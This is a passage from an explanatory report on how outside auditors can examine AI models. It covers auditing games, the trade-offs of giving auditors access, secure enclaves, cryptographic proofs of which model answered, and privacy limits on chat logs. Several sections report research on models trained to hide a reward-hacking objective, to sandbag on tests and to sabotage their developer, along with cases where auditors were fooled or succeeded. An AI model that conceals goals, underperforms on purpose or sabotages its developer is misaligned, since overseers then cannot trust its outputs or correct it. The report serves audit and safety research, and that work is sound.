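where N is the number of decisions that the company could flip to widen the gap, B is the number of cases the auditor checked and s is the size of the larger group. When B is larger than N, the bound is zero.

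For example, suppose a model approves half the loan applicants in each of two groups of 500. The company could create a gap in approval rates by approving the 250 rejected applicants in the first group and rejecting the 250 approved applicants in the second, so N is 500. If an auditor checks 100 of those 500 applicants, the gap can still reach (500 − 100) / 500, or 80 percentage points. If the auditor instead picks 100 of all 1,000 applicants at random, about half the checks fall on decisions the company would not change, and the gap can reach about 90 points.

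The formula assumes that the company can build a model with any pattern of decisions. When Verma and colleagues tried the attack with ordinary classifiers, the gap grew by less than the formula allows, and larger audits reduced it further. They also cite an earlier proof that no black-box strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling if the company's model is flexible enough.

White-box access does not stop a company from replacing a model after an auditor has inspected every weight, so the auditor also needs evidence about the model that users later interact with. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists several defences against manipulation, including comparing answers with an independent source, hiding the audit questions in a larger set, and replacing queries with cryptographic proofs. It also considers a company that works through a corrupt auditor. When several auditors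 pool their results, a proof that they did the arithmetic correctly does not show that each of them entered the model's real answers.

### Games with planted secrets

Researchers can plant a hidden problem in a model to measure how well auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a secret aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The aim was to exploit errors made by reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. The researchers taught the model about these errors, trained it to exploit some of them, and trained it not to admit this. The model then exploited other errors that it had only learned about.

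Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. They searched the training data, tried prompts that got round the model's secrecy, and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that a person can label. The fourth team had only API access and failed. The game can't separate the value of internals from the value of the training data, because the three successful teams had both. It also included only one team without white-box access, though it is often cited as evidence for such access.

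Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, repeated the game with AI auditors. A single agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools found the aim in 13 per cent of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to success. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on a new game.

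The largest follow-up found less benefit from internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator examined each model with different sets of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools raised this to 52–58 per cent, and none of them used internals. One made the model continue plain text outside the chat format, another made it write the user's next message, and the third supplied the opening words of its reply. A helper model wrote varied prompts for each tool.

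White-box tools helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had been trained less strongly to hide it. On those models, the tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained more strongly to hide their behaviour, the tools made the investigator slightly worse on average. Sometimes it ignored good evidence, and sometimes a noisy tool misled it. With sparse autoencoders, it found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone, but it found the bias in 15 of 16 with each of two tools that did not use the model's internals.

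The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might use the same tools better. These results also don't mean an ordinary customer could have done as well. A commercial chat service normally adds the formatting itself, so an auditor may need the developer's cooperation to make the model write the user's message or continue plain text, though this is a much smaller request than asking for the weights.

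Access to a model's internals often adds little, partly because many models reveal what an auditor is looking for when asked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small models, each of which followed a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to describe a false rule, and others had learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

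| How the model explains itself | Ten decisions only | Plus the model's explanation | Plus the best internal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfully | 73.0 | 81.8 | 79.4 |
| Not at all | 75.0 | 76.4 | 79.7 |
| Misleadingly | 75.0 | 73.1 | 78.7 |

Access to a model's internals gave the best result only when the model's explanations were missing or false, which is the case that worries safety auditors most. The best tool traced how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. Sparse autoencoders and several other popular tools gave no reliable benefit. For models with missing or false explanations, the best tool's advantage over no tool was about 10 points when the auditor had only three decisions to learn from. That advantage shrank as the auditor saw more decisions, so more queries could replace some of the access to internals.

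Other work supports both points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in clinical models and found that black-box audits succeeded more often on models that readily stated their bias (a correlation of 0.79). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that auditing agents get no clear gain from activation oracles, which are models that describe another model's activations in words.

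Auditors have more trouble with a model that hides what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). They gave auditors the weights of five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and checking activations for signs of deception, the auditors had judged only one model correctly. They accused all three honest models of sandbagging and named one of the sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy. The activation checks had pointed to deception in a sandbagging model, but they also gave false alarms, and the auditors did not trust them.

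The auditors then got 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and judged two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning worked better than this result suggests. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers to full performance on that test, but the auditors did not have time to try it everywhere. Fine-tuning also improved some of the honest models, so a higher test score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. It was therefore more useful for learning what a model can do than for detecting sandbagging.

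A model that makes no effort to hide is much easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared two harmless ones. Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. All of these games also rely on planted behaviour, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that tools that find it may not work as well on problems that arise naturally.

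### What an auditor should ask for

For a fairness audit, an auditor with limited bargaining power should ask for more queries before asking for access to the model's internals. The same applies to auditing behaviour that a model shows openly or describes when prompted, although control over the chat format also helps there.

Permission to fine-tune a model is the most useful kind of access for finding out whether it has a dangerous ability that it does not show. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API, and developers could offer auditors a similar service for other models. An auditor needs the training data to find out where a behaviour came from.

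Access to a model's internals helps most when the auditor has reason to distrust the answers, either because the model may lie or because the developer may have substituted other answers. This access is not enough to certify that a model has no hidden aim, because lie detectors can miss unfamiliar lies and auditors with access to the weights have still misjudged most of the models they examined.

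Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit, rather than access alone. A developer that refuses to expose hidden layers could then offer more transcripts instead for a lie-detection audit, though the auditor would lose some accuracy. More transcripts would not help in an audit for substituted answers if the auditor could see only the model's final decisions.

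## Why do developers withhold models and records, and can technical safeguards answer them?

Developers often refuse auditors access to a model's internals or its training data. They fear theft of the weights, imitation of the model, loss of trade secrets, the spread of dangerous knowledge, and lawsuits. Most of these fears justify supervising auditors closely rather than keeping them out.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps the security risks of each kind of access for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts, some from AI developers. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. The safeguards in the table include secure enclaves, protected hardware that hides a computation from the machine's operator.

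| Risk | Access rated high | Suggested safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Reading the weights and other internals | Secure enclaves, systems that block exports, session logs, staff screening |
| Rebuilding the model from knowledge of its training | Training data | Narrow interfaces, need-to-know approval, a ban on keeping answers to train another model |
| Tampering with the model | Changing the weights | No separate entry |
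| Getting round safeguards | Ordinary queries; changing the weights | Isolated fine-tuning, time limits, disclosure rules |
| Using the model to do harm | Changing the weights | Vetting, access tiers, fast reporting of dangerous abilities |
| Accidental leaks | Reading internals; training data; test results | Secure enclaves, security training, a duty to report incidents |
| Stolen logins | Computing infrastructure | Hardware security keys, minimum permissions |
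| Access that outlasts the audit | Changing the weights; connected tools; computing infrastructure | Logins that expire automatically |

The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues say some of the threats are hypothetical. Their examples are real incidents, but most did not involve an auditor.

They consider permission to change the weights the riskiest kind of access overall, but they list no safeguard against tampering. A developer can largely remove that risk by letting the auditor fine-tune a separate copy that never serves customers.

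### How strong the developers' reasons are

Developers have strong reasons to guard their models' weights. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. A thief would get the model for free and could train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer could never get the copy back. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

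The risk of theft is a reason not to send auditors a copy of the model, but they rarely need one, because the developer can run their tests on its own servers. Limiting how fast data can leave those servers makes theft harder still. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes. Copying it over a connection limited to 1 megabit per second would take 37 days, while sending an auditor a thousand answers of a thousand words each would take less than a minute. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* mentions such limits as a possible future safeguard for servers that hold readable weights.

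The risk of imitation is a weaker reason to withhold access. A rival can imitate a model through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models, and developers have made similar accusations against rivals in 2026. But a rival can buy those answers through the API like any other customer, so refusing a black-box audit does almost nothing to prevent distillation.

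Grey-box access reveals more about a model. Researchers have worked out the size of a commercial model's internal layers from the probabilities it assigns to words. Bucknall and colleagues think legal agreements with auditors could handle this risk. They also suggest, more tentatively, software that detects the regular pattern of queries such an attack needs.

Trade secrets about training are harder to protect, because a ban on copying files doesn't stop someone from remembering a useful method. They are also valuable. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputers, but developers already accept that risk with their own staff. A developer can reduce the risk from auditors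 by sharing only the methods that bear on the audit question and by barring the auditors from working for competitors for a while.

Secrecy about model versions also makes it easier for a developer to pass an audit with one model and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number. Because the number would reveal nothing about how the model works, trade secrecy is a weak reason for refusing to provide it.

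The best reason for restricting who can take part in an audit is that auditors may handle dangerous information, and a leak would hurt the public as well as the company. To find out the most a model can do, auditors need a version without safeguards, which an attacker would also want. A list of weaknesses that the developer has not yet fixed is similarly useful to both. These risks justify vetting auditors and keeping teams small, but not refusing everyone, since the model would still have the dangerous ability even if nobody audited it.

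Fear of lawsuits over training data is the least persuasive reason for secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers may keep datasets secret to avoid copyright claims or to conceal evidence that they mishandled data. Such secrecy is most useful to a company that has broken the law. Technical safeguards can't answer this objection, because the company fears what an accurate audit would find. Datasets also hold personal information, which is a better reason to limit access.

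A developer could offer a search tool that reports whether a particular work is in the dataset, which would help a novelist who suspects copying. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that it is probably not enough for an auditor looking for harmful material in general, because the auditor can't name each item in advance.

### The auditor has secrets too

A developer that sees an auditor's test questions can train its model on them, even by accident if logs of the test end up in the next training dataset. A high score may then show only that the model has memorised the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also be dangerous in themselves.

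Bucknall and colleagues call this conflict the mutual privacy problem. Let P_M be what the developer wants to hide and R_E what the auditor needs from the developer. Let P_E be what the auditor wants to hide and R_M what the developer needs from the auditor. The problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The second overlap is less obvious, because an audit can work without the developer knowing the auditor's questions. But the developer wants to confirm that the auditor stays within the agreed limits and handles material securely, and the easiest way to do that is to watch the audit, which reveals the questions.

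Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars recognised the official test from the steering wheel's position, the speed and other signals, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when an audit is taking place and controls the servers.

The usual remedy is a promise of zero data retention, meaning that the company keeps no record of the queries, but auditors generally can't check this. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes a November 2026 investigation in which the security company Dragos found evidence of privacy failures at several companies that run AI models for customers. Some of the affected requests had specified zero data retention. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to such companies, then removed 125 endpoints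 (connections to particular models) from its zero-retention list. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, had avoided this risk in their earlier test of OpenAI's o3 model by using a "semi-private" set of questions and keeping their fully private set away from the company's API.

One reasonable objection to secret tests is that nobody outside can tell whether the questions are any good. Another is that a developer may know better than the auditor how to get the most out of its model. After METR audited one of its models, Anthropic said that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's method. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors to address the concern about quality, and giving them more information about the model so that they need less help from the developer. An auditor could also run the secret test first, then explain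 the method and let the developer help with a second round.

### Supervised rooms

The simplest safeguard is to have the auditor work in a room at the developer's office, on a company laptop that can't send files out, while software records the session. This protects the model's weights well and doesn't slow the model down. It works less well for trade secrets, since the auditor can still remember what was on the screen.

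An auditor in the room has no proof that the model on the laptop is the one customers use. The developer can also see every question the auditor asks, because the session is recorded. The auditor can work only when the room is open and may need permission to install each tool, which takes up much of a short engagement.

A neutral intermediary could supervise instead of the developer's staff. Bucknall and colleagues suggest one who sees everything and passes on only what each side needs to know. This needs no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

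### Auditors' own security

Auditors can also protect the developer's information on their own systems. METR said in February 2026 that it sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted even within METR. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everybody in the conversation knows its real name. Only the researchers testing a model can see its answers.

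New METR staff practise responding to awkward questions, because even saying that METR does *not* have access to a model can reveal who does. The policy also warns about calendar entries that appear on the screens outside meeting rooms. Most services METR uses accept logins only from approved devices, and monitoring software checks for signs of stolen accounts or unusual access to data.

These measures contributed to METR's SOC 2 Type I certification. In a Type I examination, an outside accountant assesses the design of an organisation's security controls on a single date, but not whether they worked over the following months. The measures do not hide METR's questions from a developer that runs the model on its own servers.

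They take staff time that a three-person university group may not have, though they don't slow the model. They also restrict what auditors say in public. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers. Outside official communications, it asks them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that a developer has nothing close to a certain level of capability. These rules protect developers' secrets, but the people who know most about unreleased models can then say less about them than other experts can.

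### Interfaces that return only approved results

With this approach, the auditor never handles the model. Bucknall and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal in which the auditor writes test code and the developer reads and approves it before it runs on the private model or dataset. For example, the code might train the classifier to detect a user's politics from the activations, and return only its accuracy. This gives the auditor a white-box result without revealing the model's weights.

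The auditor still has to trust that the developer ran the code on the right model and returned the true result. The developer also reads the test before running it, so it could prepare the model or refuse a test that might embarrass the company. The computation takes about as long as usual, but the auditor has to wait for approval of each new test. This arrangement suits an auditor with a fixed list of measurements much better than one who is following up a strange answer.

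### Secure enclaves

An enclave can hide the model from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the developer. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign statements about the software it is running. The chip also encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end, so someone who opened the machine and read its memory would see only encrypted data.

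Trask and colleagues set out a procedure for using an enclave in an audit:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the test, and one of them rents the enclave from a cloud company. The only extra power this party gets is the ability to switch it off.
2. Each side asks the chip for an attestation, a signed report that contains a fingerprint of all the software loaded. They compare it with the fingerprint of the software they expected, and send nothing if the two differ.
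3. The developer uploads the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor uploads the encrypted questions and the code for the test.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either side may hide parts of its code, but software checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, which can't send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

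A 2024 trial by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, and five rows of test data. The 2026 pilot was the first to protect both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets. It tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions, which no model had ever processed, covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and graded them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private questions in a second test.

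The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude, but Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. Some of its code for running Gemini used private components that would have taken too much engineering work to rewrite, so outsiders could not fully check that the code kept the questions inside the enclave. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google employees also co-wrote the paper. The pilot made a leak of the questions much less likely, but a sceptical auditor would want somebody other than the developer to host the enclave and verify the attestation.

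An enclave also doesn't prove that the public product uses the same model, filters and hidden instructions as the system inside it. Cloud services have started to address part of this problem. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes which versions of the model, software and hidden instructions it has approved, and lets outsiders verify the policy. An AI developer could offer the same for its chatbot.

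Trask and colleagues put the slowdown below 5 per cent, a figure taken from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than from the pilot. Even a slowdown several times larger would hardly matter for most audits. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

Model size is a bigger technical problem, because the pilot ran on a single Nvidia H100 AI chip and the largest models need many chips working together. Not all AI chips fully support this kind of protection. Anthropic, which is researching a similar system to protect its weights and its users' prompts, says it will have to rely on its computing suppliers for physical security for now.

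Future chips might have such guarantees built in. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would reveal only a test's final result to either side. That is very private, but an auditor who receives only a score can't read the answers to check the grading. The Google pilot was more useful in this respect because AVERI got the answers.

### Proofs that a stated model gave an answer

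A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that applies this method to a model's answers. The developer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the weights that doesn't reveal them. It then attaches a proof to each answer, so anyone can check that a model with those weights produced the answer. This method doesn't depend on how the answers read, unlike the statistical tests of text, which struggle to detect a compressed copy or the previous release.

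Anthropic and its academic partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

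Proving which model produced an answer with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing the answer, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

At these rates, it would be impractical for a developer to prove every answer it gives to the public, but it could prove the answers in many audits. The table assumes 1,024 tokens per request, one H100 for the proofs and one computer to check them.

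| Answers to prove | Time to make the proofs | Size of the proofs | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 minutes | 0.6 GB | 9 minutes |
| 3,000 | 8 hours | 56 GB | 14 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 323 days | 56,000 GB | 590 days |

An auditor can avoid most of this work by requesting proofs for only a random sample of answers, chosen after the answers arrive. If the developer used a different model for one answer in ten, 30 proofs would expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. The developer would have to keep what it needs to prove any of the answers, and the auditor would have to count a missing proof as a failure.

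A FlashProve proof covers only the model's identity, not whether the model is safe or whether the developer gives other customers the same one. Filters can still block or replace an answer after the model has written it. The developer also needs the auditor's question to run the model and make the proof, so the test doesn't stay secret. Bucknall and colleagues found the same limitation in earlier proposals for audits with zero-knowledge proofs.

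The code needs more checking too. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol accepts only valid claims and keeps the weights hidden. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The program that generates the protocol's proofs has not been formally checked. An error there shouldn't make a sound checker accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the weights, which developers want to avoid.

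Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress", and Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other developer plans to deploy it yet. Auditors would get the most from it by combining it with an enclave, where they could run their secret questions and which would also compute the commitment for the weights tested. They could then open ordinary customer accounts, ask the public product some harmless questions, and demand proofs that match that commitment. The developer would never see the secret questions and would find it hard to pass the test with one model and sell another.

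## How do privacy and storage limit the use of logs and personal data?

An enclave or a cryptographic proof can show which model an auditor tested, but not what people use the model for. The logs contain that information, so an auditor who has them can count how often a harm occurs instead of having to guess what users ask.

Even the developer can guess wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had looked good in the company's standard tests and in a trial on a small share of users, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of complaints. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken over long conversations, which a test made of short questions would miss.

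Companies can also use logs to estimate how common a problem is among their users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. People outside the company could not have made this estimate and cannot check it.

### What privacy law allows

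Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, for each use of personal data. It can't freely reuse data it collected to run a chatbot. The GDPR is more lenient about reuse for scientific research with suitable safeguards, which helps a university more than a commercial auditor. Companies must also delete personal data when they no longer need it, and people can often demand deletion sooner.

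User consent doesn't solve the privacy problem with sharing conversations, because people write about others. A user may agree to share a chat about a divorce, for example, without the former spouse's consent. Training data raises similar problems. Bucknall and colleagues note that it can include what people posted on the developer's other services, such as Facebook or YouTube, and that even transferring it privately may raise objections under the GDPR.

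Truly anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but free text is hard to make anonymous. According to The Decoder, OpenAI describes its chat logs as unstructured, often longer than 5,000 words and liable to contain addresses or passwords. Software can recognise a phone number by its format, but it has more trouble detecting indirect clues to identity, such as a writer's mention of being the only vet on a small island.

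In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, replacing each name with a number. Reporters at the New York Times soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia, from her searches. Removing more text would have protected her better, but doing so can also remove evidence that auditors need. If software masks every place name in a chatbot's logs, an auditor can't find out whether the chatbot gives worse answers about some places than others.

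### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The best-documented attempt by outsiders to obtain a chatbot's logs is a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and other publishers brought similar suits. They wanted the logs so they could measure how often ChatGPT repeats their work. An auditor might want to measure the same thing, but the publishers had a court that could order access.

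On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to people who were not involved in the lawsuit. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, as MLex reported in *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

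The two sides also fought over how many chats OpenAI should share. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* puts the first demand at 1.4 billion. The publishers later asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million. It then resisted handing over all 20 million and proposed to search them itself and share only the relevant ones. In its objection to the court, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the 20 million had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's answers infringe copyright, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant chats.

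Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that chats that don't contain the publishers' articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. An auditor also needs the chats that a search doesn't return, because they can't calculate a failure rate or find what the search missed from the results alone.

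Wang relied on three safeguards for users' privacy. The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the publishers could do with the data. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the privacy objection and upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had cited a wiretap case, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy because they gave their words to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI keeps them in the normal course of business.

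In a July 2026 motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) say that the first version of the sample contained over 19 billion redactions, or roughly 950 per chat. OpenAI had used an AI tool to make them, with extra layers added for the purpose. Wang called the result "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived on 22 January 2026, a week before the period for gathering evidence ended. The publishers say that it still hides some of their names and web domains, which makes it hard to search for their articles.

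Removing identifying details doesn't take much labour. An OpenAI engineer estimated that de-identifying 20 million chats would take three to four weeks, with one person spending a fifth of their time on it. That is less than one working week of labour, plus the cost of computing.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The number matches the combined size of two collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI had already removed identifying details from both for its own research. OpenAI later said the larger collection had been on a computer open to the publishers' experts since April 2025. The publishers hadn't recognised it. OpenAI had also told them it had no document explaining every field in its conversation logs. An auditor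 therefore needs the data, a guide to it and somebody who can answer questions about it.

In the motion, the publishers make the more serious allegations that OpenAI deleted billions of chats after the Times sued, kept deleting them after the May 2025 order, and wrongly told the court that it could not search its logs for their articles. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices in a hard-fought case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

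OpenAI has since used the sample in its defence. Its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is 1.2 per million chats, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.8 if the sample was random.

The publishers argue that the sample wasn't random. OpenAI had replaced more than a million of the selected chats because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The replacements alone probably don't explain the low count of verbatim copies. For the true rate to be ten times higher, the missing chats would have to contain copied articles about 100 times as often as the rest. But no sample could include chats that OpenAI had deleted before the sampling, and the count leaves out close paraphrases. As of 11 November 2026,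 Stein had not ruled on whether the training was fair use, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

The News Plaintiffs' lawsuit is good evidence that outsiders can study millions of private chats under supervision. In another lawsuit, Anthropic was willing to produce five million conversations, according to OpenAI. But the News Plaintiffs count at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences in seeking the logs, and an auditor can't file a motion to get access. The protective order also covers only this lawsuit, so the publishers can't share the sample with, for example, a researcher studying medical advice.

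### Measuring bias without knowing who people are

A fairness auditor needs facts about users that a developer often doesn't have and may not be allowed to collect. To find out whether a lender's model rejects Black applicants more often than others, the auditor must know which applicants are Black. US rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race, except for mortgages. The GDPR bans processing data on ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

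The usual way round this is to infer the missing fact. American auditors often estimate race from a person's surname and address. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and the estimate is right 80 per cent of the time for each. If the groups' true approval rates are a and b, the measured gap is

(0.8a + 0.2b) − (0.2a + 0.8b) = 0.6(a − b)

A real gap of 10 points would appear as 6 points if the method's mistakes were unrelated to the lending decisions. If the method identifies Black applicants more often in poor neighbourhoods, where lenders also reject more people, it can exaggerate the gap instead. Paired test applications avoid personal data, but they involve only invented people.

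Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exceptionally allows providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Providers must protect the data, restrict and document access to it, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

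The provider also may not transmit the data to other parties or let them access it, so the exception helps a company audit itself rather than helping outsiders. A contractor working for the company might argue that it is not another party, but an independent auditor could hardly do so. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the exception to a new Article 4a and extending it to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them. The proposal kept the condition about other parties.

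An independent auditor can still recruit volunteers who state their ethnicity or health and agree to have their results studied. Alternatively, the company can run the auditor's calculation on its own data and return only the totals for each group.

### Summaries, noise, donations and developer-run queries

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, lets staff study conversations without reading them. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups that come from too few users and finally checks for any remaining private details. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics Anthropic already knew, Clio identified the topics with 94 per cent accuracy.

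The minimum group size protects people with unusual problems, but it also hides rare harms. Something that happens 24 times in 20 million chats would probably never appear. Clio can group chats only by what their summaries mention. If the model doesn't recognise subtly bad medical advice, it may put the chat under "health questions" with thousands of others that contain good advice. An outsider who receives the groups cannot check them against the conversations. Anthropic has since used Clio in its regular reports on how people use Claude at work. In 2025 Google researchers published Urania, a similar system with a mathematical privacy guarantee.

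Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. For a simple count, a standard method adds random noise that stays within 3/ε of zero 95 per cent of the time. At ε = 0.1 that margin is about 30, which would hardly affect a count of 24,000 but would make a count of 24 useless. If one person can account for up to ten of the cases, the noise has to be ten times larger.

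An undisclosed omission from a dataset is much more dangerous than noise of a known size, which an auditor can allow for. Researchers who used Facebook's data discovered this in 2021. Facebook had given academics in a partnership called Social Science One a dataset, with noise added, on how people viewed and shared web links. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found that its numbers didn't match a report Facebook had published. Facebook then apologised and admitted that the dataset left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not detect. By then, researchers had spent months or years on the data. The EU has since given approved researchers a legal right to some data from the largest platforms, but this doesn't guarantee that the data is complete.

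Auditors can collect donated data without the developer's help. For the WildChat dataset, researchers set up a website that gave free access to ChatGPT's models to people who agreed to share their conversations, and collected about a million. Users can also download their ChatGPT history and give it to an auditor. But volunteers differ from other users, and people are least likely to donate the conversations that embarrass them. WildChat is good for finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test, but it's a poor basis for estimating how common those failures are among ordinary users.

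The remaining option is for the developer to run the auditor's query and return the answer. This exposes the least personal data and is close to what OpenAI offered the publishers. It also requires the most trust in the developer, who decides which logs to search and whether a search is possible.

An auditor could test a developer's search of its logs by planting conversations that contain the problem being searched for. Suppose the auditor holds 200 such conversations through several kinds of account, without telling the developer which accounts they are. If the search finds only 120 of them, it is missing about 40 per cent of such cases. Planted conversations can reveal a badly written query, or a missing category of user if the auditor's accounts cover that category. They wouldn't help with logs from before the audit began.

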